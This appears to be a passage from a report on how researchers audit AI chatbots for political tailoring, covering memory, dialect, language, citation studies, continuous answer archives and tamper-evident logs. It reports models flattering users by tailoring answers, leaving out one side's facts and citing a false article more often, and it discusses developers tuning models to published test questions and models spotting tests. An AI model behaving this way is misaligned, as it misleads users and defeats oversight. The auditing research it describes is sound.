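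Multiple-choice questions make such switches easy to count, but they may also produce some of them. A model that has to pick a letter can't answer that it depends on the size of the farm. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues counted how often the open-weight models switched sides when a question used one camp's vocabulary instead of the other's, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". The models switched in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of pairs with written answers. For the three closed models, the figures were 7.3% and 1.2%. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, switched in 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs, far more often than the other two. The figures for written answers are less certain because they depend on which AI model judges the answers. For the open-weight models, the figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across judges.

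Written answers leave more room for shifts of emphasis. A chatbot can tell the farmer how the subsidy protects rural jobs and tell the investor what it costs taxpayers, and both answers can be accurate. Fu and colleagues had their panel flag answers that left out one side's facts or arguments. The flagged share rose from 9% at baseline to 20% when the model was given the user's group, 28% when the user stated an opinion, and 39% with both. Such omissions are close to what the senators did in their letters, and could mislead users in the same way even if every statement is true.

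None of these audits counted how often a model's written answers to users with different politics contradict each other. Törnberg and Schimmel used only multiple-choice questions, as did Macmillan-Scott and colleagues when they varied the user. Fu and colleagues collected written answers but scored how far left or right they were, and an answer can move several points on that scale just by leaving out an argument.

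To count contradictions, a researcher could collect, say, 50 written answers to a conservative user and 50 to a progressive one, then ask people who don't know which user got which answer whether pairs of answers conflict. She would also need them to judge pairs of answers to the same user, because a model can contradict itself by chance. If 12% of the pairs from different users conflicted and 4% of the pairs from the same user did (invented figures), tailoring would account for about 8 of the 12 percentage points. Few real users state their party before asking about policy, so she would also have to test how much a chatbot tailors its answers to politics it has inferred or remembered.

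## Testing AI models on identity they infer or remember

Tests that open with a phrase like "As a conservative Republican" show how a model responds to a stated political identity, but not how often real users get tailored answers, because a chatbot usually has to infer a user's identity from other clues.

The user may have revealed details about herself earlier in the conversation, or the chatbot may have stored them from a previous one, a feature called memory. Her spelling, vocabulary or dialect can suggest her age, region or politics, and the language she writes in is a clue to where she comes from.

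*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Reddit and Debate.org. Both could reliably identify a writer's political alignment, even from posts that weren't explicitly political. A chatbot may therefore be able to infer a farmer's politics even if she has only asked it about tractors and hunting. But a model that can infer a user's politics doesn't necessarily use that inference in its answers.

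### Views revealed in conversation

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested whether AI systems can guess a user's politics and whether the guess changes their answers. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, a user chatted for seven turns and revealed her view on a topic such as abortion, without naming a party. She then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", pressed twice for a direct answer, and asked the system to place her on a scale from conservative to liberal. On the three topics where users held a full range of views, every system ordered them correctly on that scale.

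The answers on abortion varied much more between systems. Timoneda scored them from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and counted an answer as a refusal if it gave both sides without choosing one. GPT-5.5 took a position more than 90% of the time, and its average score ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused about three-quarters of the time. Its other answers averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and leaned liberal for everyone else, which is a contradiction by the test used for politicians. Google's Gemma 4 refused all 900 times.

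Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The positions it took didn't consistently favour either side. This unequal treatment is hard to notice because a user who doesn't get a position can't know that somebody else did.

The system didn't have to infer the user's views on abortion, though, because she had just stated them. A question about gun control at the end of those conversations was a stricter test, because she hadn't mentioned guns. Only Grok 4.3's answers followed the politics implied by her views on abortion. The other systems could roughly infer her politics, but showed no sign of using this when answering about gun control. They were able to adapt to users, since all six systems readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza.

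### Two weeks of real conversations

Scripted users argue for their views over several turns, which many real users never do. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) instead used real users' chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built for the study, running on GPT-4.1 Mini, for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. They sent an average of 90 messages each, many about writing, coursework and everyday advice.

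The researchers then gave each student's history to GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Sonnet 4 and asked the model to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. They also made the same request without the history. The students saw the two answers together, in random order, and rated each from 1 ("very dissimilar to my political views") to 4 ("very similar").

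With the history added, average ratings rose by 0.18 points for Claude and fell by 0.04 for GPT, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

The result depended on how accurately the model inferred the student's politics. Jain and colleagues had each model describe those politics from the history, and the student rated the description. Claude's descriptions were somewhat accurate for 45% of the students, and GPT's for 71%. When the student rated the description very accurate, the history moved Claude's answers about 0.4 points closer to her views on a four-point scale than when Claude had declined to guess. For GPT the difference was about 0.24 points. These shifts are modest, but an audit that averaged over all users would have missed them.

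The students also gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of pairs. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that users notice the effect of context. The differences may be mostly chance, because a model asked for "one policy" can pick a different one each time. The students never rated two answers both written without the history, which would have shown how often ratings differ by chance. The question also makes it easy for a model to shift emphasis, such as by explaining border security to a conservative and work visas to a liberal.

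### What a chatbot stores

Commercial chatbots usually keep condensed notes on what a user has written and add some of them to later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for this feature, uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a user's stored belief, such as a political stance, influences an answer that should be neutral and factual.

Jain and colleagues tested how condensed notes about a user affect a model's personal advice rather than its political answers. They used ten situations in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and measured how often a model suggested no fault on that person's part. The notes raised that share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. The effects of full conversation histories on the first three models were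 much smaller, at 12, 2 and 4 points. Part of the difference may come from an instruction to personalise that accompanied the notes.

Some of this extra agreement did not depend on who the user was. Long conversations with no personal details still raised the share by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. *OP-Bench* (2026) similarly found that switching memory on made a model's wording more deferential for users of every background. A model that agrees a little more with everybody will still give a farmer and an investor more divergent answers if they express opposite opinions.

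A model's answers also depend on what its memory holds about its earlier replies. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested a memory system called Zep on moral questions the user had earlier gotten wrong. The model gave in to the user 24.8% of the time if the assistant had supported the mistake in the earlier conversation, and 15.7% if it had challenged it.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to plant political views in ChatGPT's memory. They opened new accounts and expressed typically Republican views in one and typically Democratic views in another, on abortion, guns, vaccines and diversity programmes. ChatGPT saved nothing when they only repeated the statements, even up to ten times. It saved the Democratic user's view on abortion after eight messages of discussion, then saved her support for diversity programmes at once. It had still not saved the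 Republican user's opposition to diversity programmes after 20 messages, so the researchers had to write "Remember that I oppose DEI programs". The difference could be chance, since there was only one account for each side, but the results show that testers have little control over what ChatGPT saves.

The researchers then asked eight neutral questions in new chats. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested supporting local businesses to the Republican account and expanding diversity initiatives to the Democratic one. The answers differed more when they put the same views in ChatGPT's custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves. ChatGPT then recommended finishing the border barriers to the Republican account and automatic voter registration to the Democratic one. The accounts got much the same answer about the effects of climate change.

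The study's numbers are weaker evidence than its examples. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu scored the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of words the answers shared by the number of distinct words across both. Answers from the Republican and Democratic memory accounts scored 0.24 on average. But the Republican persona's answers with memory and with custom instructions scored 0.23, so answers for the same persona were no more alike than answers for opposite ones. The researchers also asked most questions only once per condition, so many of the smaller differences in wording could be due to chance, though the difference over border barriers is hard to attribute to it.

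### The same search results, different sources

A chatbot that searches the web can also tailor which sources it cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduced TRACE, free software for testing this. TRACE runs a model inside an open-source program that supplies the model's instructions, search tool and memory. A researcher can change one of these at a time and see everything the program sends to the model.

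Hagar asked three models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, every model got the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article that made a false or conspiratorial claim. Only the memory varied, with each model given either one of nine short memories, such as "The user identifies as a Republican", or none. Hagar ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

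| Memory | Effect, averaged over the six models |
|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | That publisher is in the first three citations 33 points more often |
| Likes a centrist publisher | 33 points more often |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | 39 points more often |
| Republican | First three citations move right by 0.125 |
| Democrat | Move left by 0.035, not significant |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Move right by 0.123; false article cited 6.3 points more often |
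| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

The scale for political balance runs from −1 (only left-leaning sources) to 1 (only right-leaning ones). Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one among three citations moves the score by two-thirds, so a shift of 0.125 is about one such replacement in every five answers. The models already leaned left without any memory, which may be why the Democratic memory had so little effect. There was also no significant effect from telling the models that the user was a professor (an occupation that leans Democratic) or an estate agent (one that leans Republican). The models responded to an explicit label but not to a hint, much as Timoneda found with gun control.

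The 6.3-point rise in citations of false articles is an average across models whose results differed widely. With the distrust memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 54% of answers, up from 24%. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%, and the OpenAI models never cited it. Only the change for Opus was statistically significant, and without Opus the average rise would be 1.6 points. Besides distrust, the memory included the detail that the user was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, so an answer might cite the false article in order to rebut it.

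A model can serve a user well by citing a newspaper the user likes. This becomes a problem when people with opposite politics ask what happened in an election and get different evidence without knowing it.

Users could easily fail to notice that a model gives different people different sources. Suppose a farmer and an investor both ask whether a crop subsidy works, and both read that economists disagree. The farmer's links go to a farming paper that defends the subsidy, and the investor's go to a business paper that attacks it. Neither answer says anything false or one-sided, so a fact-checker who saw only one would have no complaint. Somebody would have to compare the links to see the difference, as with the German climate ads that looked ordinary one at a time. Hagar measured the citations but not the wording of the answers, so his experiment can't show how often the text stays the same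 while the sources change.

Users don't seem to find personalised answers odd. In an experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over several sessions rated its answers as equally appropriate with and without personalisation.

### Dialect and style

Writing style is harder to test than memory because a tester can't change a question's style without changing its words, and some words imply a political position. The earlier finding that models switch sides when a question uses "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants" could mean that they infer a conservative user, or only that they respond to the wording itself. Dialect allows a cleaner comparison because a tester can write the same question in two dialects and ask native speakers to confirm that both versions mean the same thing.

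Anyone testing a model also has to decide which answers should change. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), a medical reviewer labelled which health answers should depend on the user's identity. A user's age can matter to a diagnosis, for example, but it should not change what the model says about whether a subsidy raises food prices.

### Asking in another language

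A model's answers can vary by language because it knows less or expresses itself worse in one language, or because it takes a different position in that language. Only the second case is like that of a leader who tells foreigners something he wouldn't tell voters at home.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models' answers about elections and mostly found the first problem. The researchers asked each model 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary questions about voting, and five were built around false or misleading claims.

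On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Nearly two-thirds of that gap came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. The worst example was the simple question of whether people can vote by mail, on which 42% of Spanish answers were good enough, 35 points below the English figure. GPT-5.5 scored only 7 points lower in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%.

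The models refuted the claim in the misleading questions 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. So Spanish speakers got worse service, but the models didn't take a different position on election fraud with them. Each question was asked only once in each language, so the scores for individual models are rough.

The two problems are harder to separate on questions of opinion, which have no correct answer to check against. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while Mistral's model did so on 50%.

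Mistral's model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with tens of thousands of speakers. But it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers. Llama voted yes 94% of the time in Italian. Referendums come from both left and right, so approving nearly all of them probably reflects a tendency to say yes in Italian rather than a political position.

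Other studies also find differences that are hard to interpret. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) scored models' political stance on 62 statements in many languages. The scores varied, but for several languages, including Spanish, French and Hindi, the margin of error included zero, so the researchers couldn't rule out neutrality. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), changing the language moved models by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass. But across the 14 languages tested, a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian still landed closer to that corner than to the right-wing authoritarian one. The researchers therefore treat language as a source of measurement error and don't take the shifts as proof that models reason differently about politics for each culture.

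Testing only whether answers change with language can also miss effects that appear when the model is given a political identity. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Qwen 2.5's answers showed no clear shift between languages when it had no assigned identity, but they did when it was told to answer as a supporter of certain Argentine political movements.

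The clearest case of different treatment by language is Google's chatbot, which refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English, according to a study by Urman and Makhortykh (2025) that Timoneda cites. Google's models handle Russian well, so the refusals seem more likely to come from a rule or filter than from a lack of ability, although outsiders can't confirm this. The chatbot mostly withheld in Russian the answers it gave in English, but, as with Claude on abortion, it didn't contradict itself.

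A researcher could test whether a model is responding to the language or to the person by asking a question in English and adding "my first language is Spanish". If the answer moves towards the one the model gives in Spanish, the model is probably adapting to the user. If the answer changes only with the language of the question, the cause is more likely to be translation or the model's training data.

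### Realism and control

Every method here gives up either some realism or some control.

| Method | What is realistic | What the tester controls |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu) | The product itself, with its own memory | The messages, but not what the company stores or uses |
| Donated histories (Jain and colleagues) | Real conversations, rated by the people who had them | The questions, and whether the model sees the history |
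| Scripted conversations (Timoneda) | Several turns of ordinary talk | Everything the user says |
| Open test software (Hagar) | Current models that search and cite sources | Everything except the model |

Control matters most for finding what caused a difference in answers. Hagar's models cited more right-leaning sources when only the memory had changed, so the difference could be attributed to the memory. By contrast, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suspected that their Republican account got answers in a different layout because OpenAI was introducing a new ChatGPT format to some accounts before others.

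Realism matters most for estimating how often tailoring happens. Hagar's memories were a sentence or two long, while a real account may hold months of notes about recipes, children, work and politics. The model might overlook a political note among all the others, or many small clues might together give a stronger signal than one sentence. We can't tell which from his experiment, and the donated histories covered only two weeks.

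The methods would work better together. Researchers could collect stored memories from volunteers and run them through open software, first with the political notes removed and then with them restored. The volunteers could also ask the same questions in their own accounts. If all three methods gave similar results, the finding would be much harder to dismiss.

### What outsiders can't see

Most researchers access models through an API, a connection for software developers. Companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through it, so Jain and colleagues had to build their own. The API may also lack the consumer app's instructions and filters. This was also a problem for the election study, which tested five of its six models through an API.

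A tester using the app can't see what produced an answer. According to Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, OpenAI's help pages don't explain how ChatGPT selects and combines details from past chats. Users can read the list of saved memories, but it doesn't show which ones affected a particular answer. If ChatGPT favours the subsidy when answering a farmer, the cause could be a saved memory, a past chat, OpenAI's instructions, the model's training or chance.

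A user can roughly test whether memory changes the answers she gets by asking a question several times with memory on and several times with it off. This won't show her what the model tells other users. AI companies could measure the effect across users by rerunning a sample of consenting users' political questions with memory off and publishing how often the position or the sources changed.

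## Public records of AI answers

AI companies could measure how far their chatbots tailor political answers, but outsiders have only the answers they collect themselves. Suppose a reporter learns in November that a chatbot was telling farmers in September that the crop subsidy was safe. She can't question the September version if the company has since replaced the model or rewritten its instructions. Several research groups have therefore begun storing answers as they appear, much as the monitoring services transcribed broadcasts before anyone knew which would matter.

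### What a record has to contain

Political ad archives are a useful starting point. The table matches their fields to those an answer record needs.

| Ad archive | Answer record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Company, product and exact model version | A new model looks like the old one changing its answer |
| No equivalent | The company's standing instructions to the model, and whether the tester used the app or an API | Nobody can tell whether ordinary users would get the same answer |
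| Text | The question, any earlier conversation, and the full answer with its links | Answers to slightly different questions look like a contradiction |
| Targeting | What the prompt or the memory contained about the user | Nobody can tell what the answer was tailored to |
| Dates | Date and time | A change over time looks like a difference between audiences |
| Views | How many times the tester asked, with every answer | One odd answer looks typical |

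Some recent product changes could alter an AI's answers without any change to the underlying model, so the model version alone wouldn't explain the difference. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that around 2 February 2026 Google's AI search replaced its written summaries with lists of links, most noticeably on election questions. By 20 October, ChatGPT was using voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

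AI companies can also dispute a test because of how the researchers accessed the model. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots in which Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had run part of the test through an API, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the web version and got similar results. Readers could have judged for themselves if the researchers had published both sets of answers side by side.

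The main difference between an archive of ads and an archive of chatbot answers is whom they expose. An ad is one message to many people, so an archive can store it once and reveal only what the advertiser said. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, often in reply to something private. A farmer who asks about the subsidy might mention her debts or that she is thinking of selling her farm, and publishing the exchange would expose her far more than the company. Researchers have avoided this problem by writing the questions themselves, asking users for permission, or studying answers that were public from the start.

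### Scripted questions

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues and the likely result. They asked each question plainly and with 21 different additions, such as "I am a Democrat", "I am Hispanic" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 prompts. They gave these to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, three of which were existing models the team had connected to Google search.

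A full round produced 12,606 × 12 = 151,272 answers. The team asked 113 of the 573 questions only once a week, so an ordinary day produced 460 × 22 × 12 = 121,440. This schedule gives about 14.2 million answers over the 16 weeks from 23 July to 12 November 2024. MIT News, quoting the newsletter Tech Brew, reports a total of more than 16 million. The 1.24 million Google searches the team ran for comparison may be part of the difference.

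Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 and received another $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google, which works out to roughly 0.3 cents an answer. They kept costs down by asking for no more than 100 words and cutting off every answer after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also asked each question only once per round.

Because 14 million answers are too many to read, the researchers used software to turn each one into 384 numbers that roughly represent its meaning. They could then calculate how far each day's answer was from the same model's average answer to the same question, and look for days when the distance jumped and stayed high. Eight of the models had no internet access, so election news couldn't have caused a jump in their answers.

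Cen and colleagues found lasting jumps in the models' answers on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last coincided with an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, but they had no explanation for the other two. The changes in wording were small. On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how income groups would vote. The next day it declined again, but added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic.

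The September 3 jump is odd because it appeared in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies might have changed their election safeguards on the same day. But Cen and colleagues also switched to a new version of Perplexity's model that day, and they may have edited their own software at the same time in a way that accidentally altered the answers. An answer record should therefore also note the version of the tester's software.

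The team asked models the same question with different statements about the user and compared the answers. Every model's answers varied. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive to the user's identity and GPT-4 was usually the least, while GPT-4o responded much more to a user's political party than to other traits. Some of this variation is noise, since answers also changed from day to day when the question stayed the same.

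The measure also can't identify a contradiction. Like near-copies of an ad, two opposite answers can share most of their words and score as similar, while two compatible answers on different aspects of farming could score as very different. The team's example looks like a shift in emphasis. Asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a self-described Democrat a list that began with universal coverage, and mentioned the growing support for Medicare for All. It gave a Republican an account of Republican priorities, such as reducing government involvement. Both answers stop mid-sentence because of the 128-token limit, so we can't tell what else the model would have told either user.

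Storing the answers did let the team find a different kind of inconsistency. GPT-4o predicted the share of all voters who would expect the next generation to have a better life, and put it below its predictions for Biden voters, Harris voters and Trump voters. The overall share can't be lower than all three unless many pessimistic people were voting for other candidates. Each prediction looks reasonable on its own, so the inconsistency is only visible when they are compared. The team released the whole dataset, and *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion* (2026) has since used it to compare the models' predictions with polls.

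AI Watchman is closer to a public archive, because anyone can open its website, pick a topic and read the dated responses. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built it to track what models refuse to discuss, and describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). It covers 421 topics through 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks the software sends each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me:", and counts the responses that don't comply. DeepSeek gets the pages in Chinese as well as English.

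Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing pages about abortion medication while Texas was passing a law on the subject. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) also reports that the abortion refusals returned to their usual level a week later. A one-off audit in June or October would have missed this temporary increase.

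These refusals aren't necessarily political. In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the length of the page, though the model repeated other pages that were just as long. The software recognises most refusals by set phrases, so it could miss refusals with new wording. Since AI Watchman doesn't vary the user, it can show that a model stopped discussing a subject but not whether it stopped for everyone.

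### The same questions from real accounts

A Princeton team has put scripted questions to ChatGPT through real users' accounts. Before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 people in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that asked the questions for the team. About a week after the vote, 167 people from the same states did the same. The extension asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, so the team could compare the effect of memory with the ordinary variation between repeated answers.

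*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party. The shift was 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it, though the second figure could be chance (p = 0.07). The results are preliminary, and two AI models judged which side each answer favoured. But the results come from the product people use, and they suggest that tailoring is much milder on real accounts than in tests that tell the model the user's party.

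The larger change came after the election and affected everyone. Before the election, some of the extension's questions were about whom to vote for in the state's Senate race, given a priority such as the cost of living. ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. Afterwards the question became "Who should I have voted for", and ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, half of them with memory off. It also stopped citing Democracy Works, which it had cited in 78% of its answers to these questions before the election.

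The Princeton team points out that it can't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense. The study of paired letters to senators had the same problem, because the researchers changed more than one thing at once. Researchers could partly address this by asking about an old race in the past tense while a new one is still open. If ChatGPT names candidates freely for the old race, then either the past tense or the fact that the race is over is enough to produce the effect, even during an election season.

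### Real conversations

Researchers who write their own questions may ask things that few users would. The questions in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, come from people who got free access to OpenAI's models on a research website in return for permission to publish what they wrote. WildChat's creators used software to remove personal details and replaced users' internet addresses with codes.

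Removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published some 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from The New York Times soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname. Chatbot users tend to write much more than a few search terms. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found personal information in 48% of the translation requests in its sample, presumably because people paste in whole letters and documents. A user who agrees to publish her side of a conversation can't consent on behalf of the relatives and colleagues she mentions.

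Such collections are also poorly suited to finding audience-dependent contradictions, because two users hardly ever ask the same model the same question in the same words in the same week. They are more useful as a source of questions. A researcher could take a real question about farm policy, remove anything personal, and put it to current models, posing first as a farmer and then as an investor. She would publish the new answers but not the original conversation.

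Private companies have much bigger collections. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* claims that the company has access to more than 150 million real conversations, and counts about 40,000 prompts a week on the 2026 midterms. Evertune is promoting its own data, so its numbers call for some caution. But if they are roughly right, Evertune, which sells advice on AI, already knows far more than the public about what voters ask.

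### Grok's replies on X

Some answers are public from the start. On X, anyone can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it replies in the thread. Readers can see the question, the answer, the time and the account that asked.

Public records of AI answers help people notice when something has gone wrong. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours, partly because they could see each other's answers. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing those instructions. If a chatbot did the same in private conversations, each user might assume that the answer was a one-off mistake.

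Researchers could also run a natural version of the paired letters using Grok's replies to real users. Thousands of people may tag Grok under one popular post to ask whether it's true. A researcher could pick posts where both a conservative and a progressive asked, judging the askers' politics from their other posts, and have readers compare the two replies without knowing who got which. Grok is a good candidate because it was the only system in Timoneda's tests that carried a user's implied politics over to a new subject.

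The researcher would have to exclude cases where Grok could read its first reply before writing the second. She would also have to collect the posts quickly, since people delete them, and X has a record of obstructing researchers. Even a reliable result would apply only to Grok's public replies. Grok could answer differently when a user talks to it alone in its app, just as a politician who is consistent at rallies may say something else at a private dinner.

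### The case for monitoring all the time

Metaxa and Engler argue that occasional audits aren't enough and that researchers should question the main models every day or week, on many subjects, for years. Their case rests on four features of chatbots:

- Models and their instructions change, sometimes without an announcement.
- Most answers disappear, and nobody can recover an answer to a question that nobody asked at the time.
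- Companies put models inside larger products with their own filters and search tools, so the same model can answer differently in each.
- Memory gives each user a different version.

Metaxa also helped build AI Watchman, so she has an interest in seeing this kind of work funded, but the second point is hard to dispute. The first three points make a good case for repeating the same questions over time. The fourth supports monitoring only if the monitor poses as different kinds of users, which AI Watchman doesn't do. A weekly record of answers to an anonymous tester could run for ten years without revealing that farmers and investors were getting different answers.

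The first objection Metaxa and Engler consider is cost. They recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Repeating Cen and colleagues' whole programme 20 times would have cost about $900,000. But a monitor that looks only for tailoring can be much smaller. Suppose that every week it puts 100 questions to 10 models, asking each question 20 times as a farmer, 20 times as an investor and 20 times with no identity. That is 60,000 answers, or about $180 a week at 0.3 cents each. Longer answers with web search might cost ten times as much, but that is still less than $100,000 a year. With 20 repeats, a gap of up to 30 percentage points between the farmer and the investor on any one question could be chance, but an average over 100 questions would be far more precise.

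Cheap monitoring of this kind has to use an API, which usually lacks the consumer app's memory. Cen and colleagues left out the apps partly because of limits on how many questions they could ask and because they couldn't easily stop past chats from influencing later answers. The Princeton extension shows that the apps can be tested, but it needs new volunteers for every round.

Publishing real conversations raises serious privacy concerns, but publishing answers to scripted questions raises few because the users are invented. The Princeton design falls in between, since its questions are harmless but a personalised answer can reveal what ChatGPT has stored about a participant. At the end of each session, participants asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them, and it described past conversations about politics for 41% of them before the election and 50% afterwards. A public version of that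 record should contain scores and citations rather than full text, unless each participant has read the answers she received and agreed to their release.

Scripted questions can also be unrepresentative. Of the 573 questions in Cen and colleagues' list, 164 asked the model to predict exit polls, which few voters would think to do. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer from the University of Pennsylvania centre that Engler directs, acknowledges that automated monitoring must resemble real use to produce meaningful results, and calls for large studies of how people talk to chatbots. Choosing questions from donated conversations would largely meet this objection. Odd questions are less of a problem for comparisons over time, because a sudden change in a model's answer to one still shows that something has changed.

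The objection about tuning is harder to answer, because once a list of questions is public, a developer can train its model to give balanced, identical answers to those questions and change nothing else. Cen and colleagues publish their list, and so does AI Watchman. Examiners usually deal with this by keeping some questions secret and comparing the results on the secret and published questions. If the gap between the answers given to a farmer and an investor were 0.1 points on the published questions and 0.6 on the secret ones (invented figures), that would suggest the developer had tuned the model to the published list.

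An AI company receives every question people ask its model, so a secret list of test questions stays secret only until its first use. Testers would need fresh questions each round, plus a few old ones to compare results across rounds. They would also have to avoid looking like testers. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models already infer from a bare multiple-choice question that a researcher is asking. Questions in ordinary language from ordinary accounts would be much harder to identify as tests.

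Metaxa and Engler also expect some companies to threaten researchers with legal action, as social media companies have done, and want legislators to protect this kind of work. Facebook's treatment of the NYU researchers makes that fear reasonable. Help from AI companies has been mixed so far. OpenAI and Google gave Cen and colleagues free credits, while Anthropic and Perplexity were asked but didn't.

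Continuous records might support the case for less tailoring. Cen told Fortune (2025) that developers could start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the user shape the conversation from there. If a developer tried this, records from before and after the change would show whether farmers and investors had started getting more similar answers.

### What the law requires in late 2026

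No law in the EU or the United States appears to require an AI company to publish what its chatbot tells people about politics. The closest is the EU's Digital Services Act, which now covers ChatGPT as a search engine. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the act fits chatbots awkwardly because it deals with services that pass on what their users write, whereas a chatbot writes the answers itself. Treating ChatGPT as a search engine partly solves this problem, because the largest search engines have to assess and reduce risks to elections. The act also gives researchers a slow route to non-public data, which could in principle show how answers vary between users.

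The same act requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public archive of the ads they show, for a year after each ad last runs. The archive should include any ads that ChatGPT shows to people in the EU, but it wouldn't include the answers beside them. If a farmer and an investor saw the same fertiliser ad under opposite answers about the subsidy, the archive would contain the ad but neither answer. ChatGPT may not show political ads at all, because OpenAI's policies rule them out, according to *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026).

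The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, including those intended to influence how people vote. A general-purpose chatbot isn't intended for that, and the logs wouldn't be public anyway. Some groups want regulators to enforce existing rules more forcefully. An alliance of media companies and nonprofits has complained that Google's AI answers break the Digital Services Act.

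American law requires less. Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review that found state bills on election misinformation from chatbots but no enacted laws. Voters therefore depend mostly on the companies' own promises. Prem and Kshirsagar compared these promises and found, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic both direct voting questions to material from Democracy Works, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to volunteer political opinions. They didn't test whether the policies work. The companies can change them at any time, and the public needs an outside record to notice unannounced changes.

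### What a tamper-evident log could prove

Outsiders can store answers, but they have to rely on the company to tell them which model and instructions produced them. Web security has dealt with a similar problem. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites, has issued the site a certificate. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves certificates for sites including Google's, which let them impersonate those sites. Authorities now enter new certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't request.

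The logs are useful because nobody can quietly rewrite them. The software uses a hash function to turn each entry into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if even one letter of the entry changes. It joins the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left for the whole log. Anyone who has kept last month's final fingerprint can check that this month's log only adds entries to last month's. Checking that a single entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

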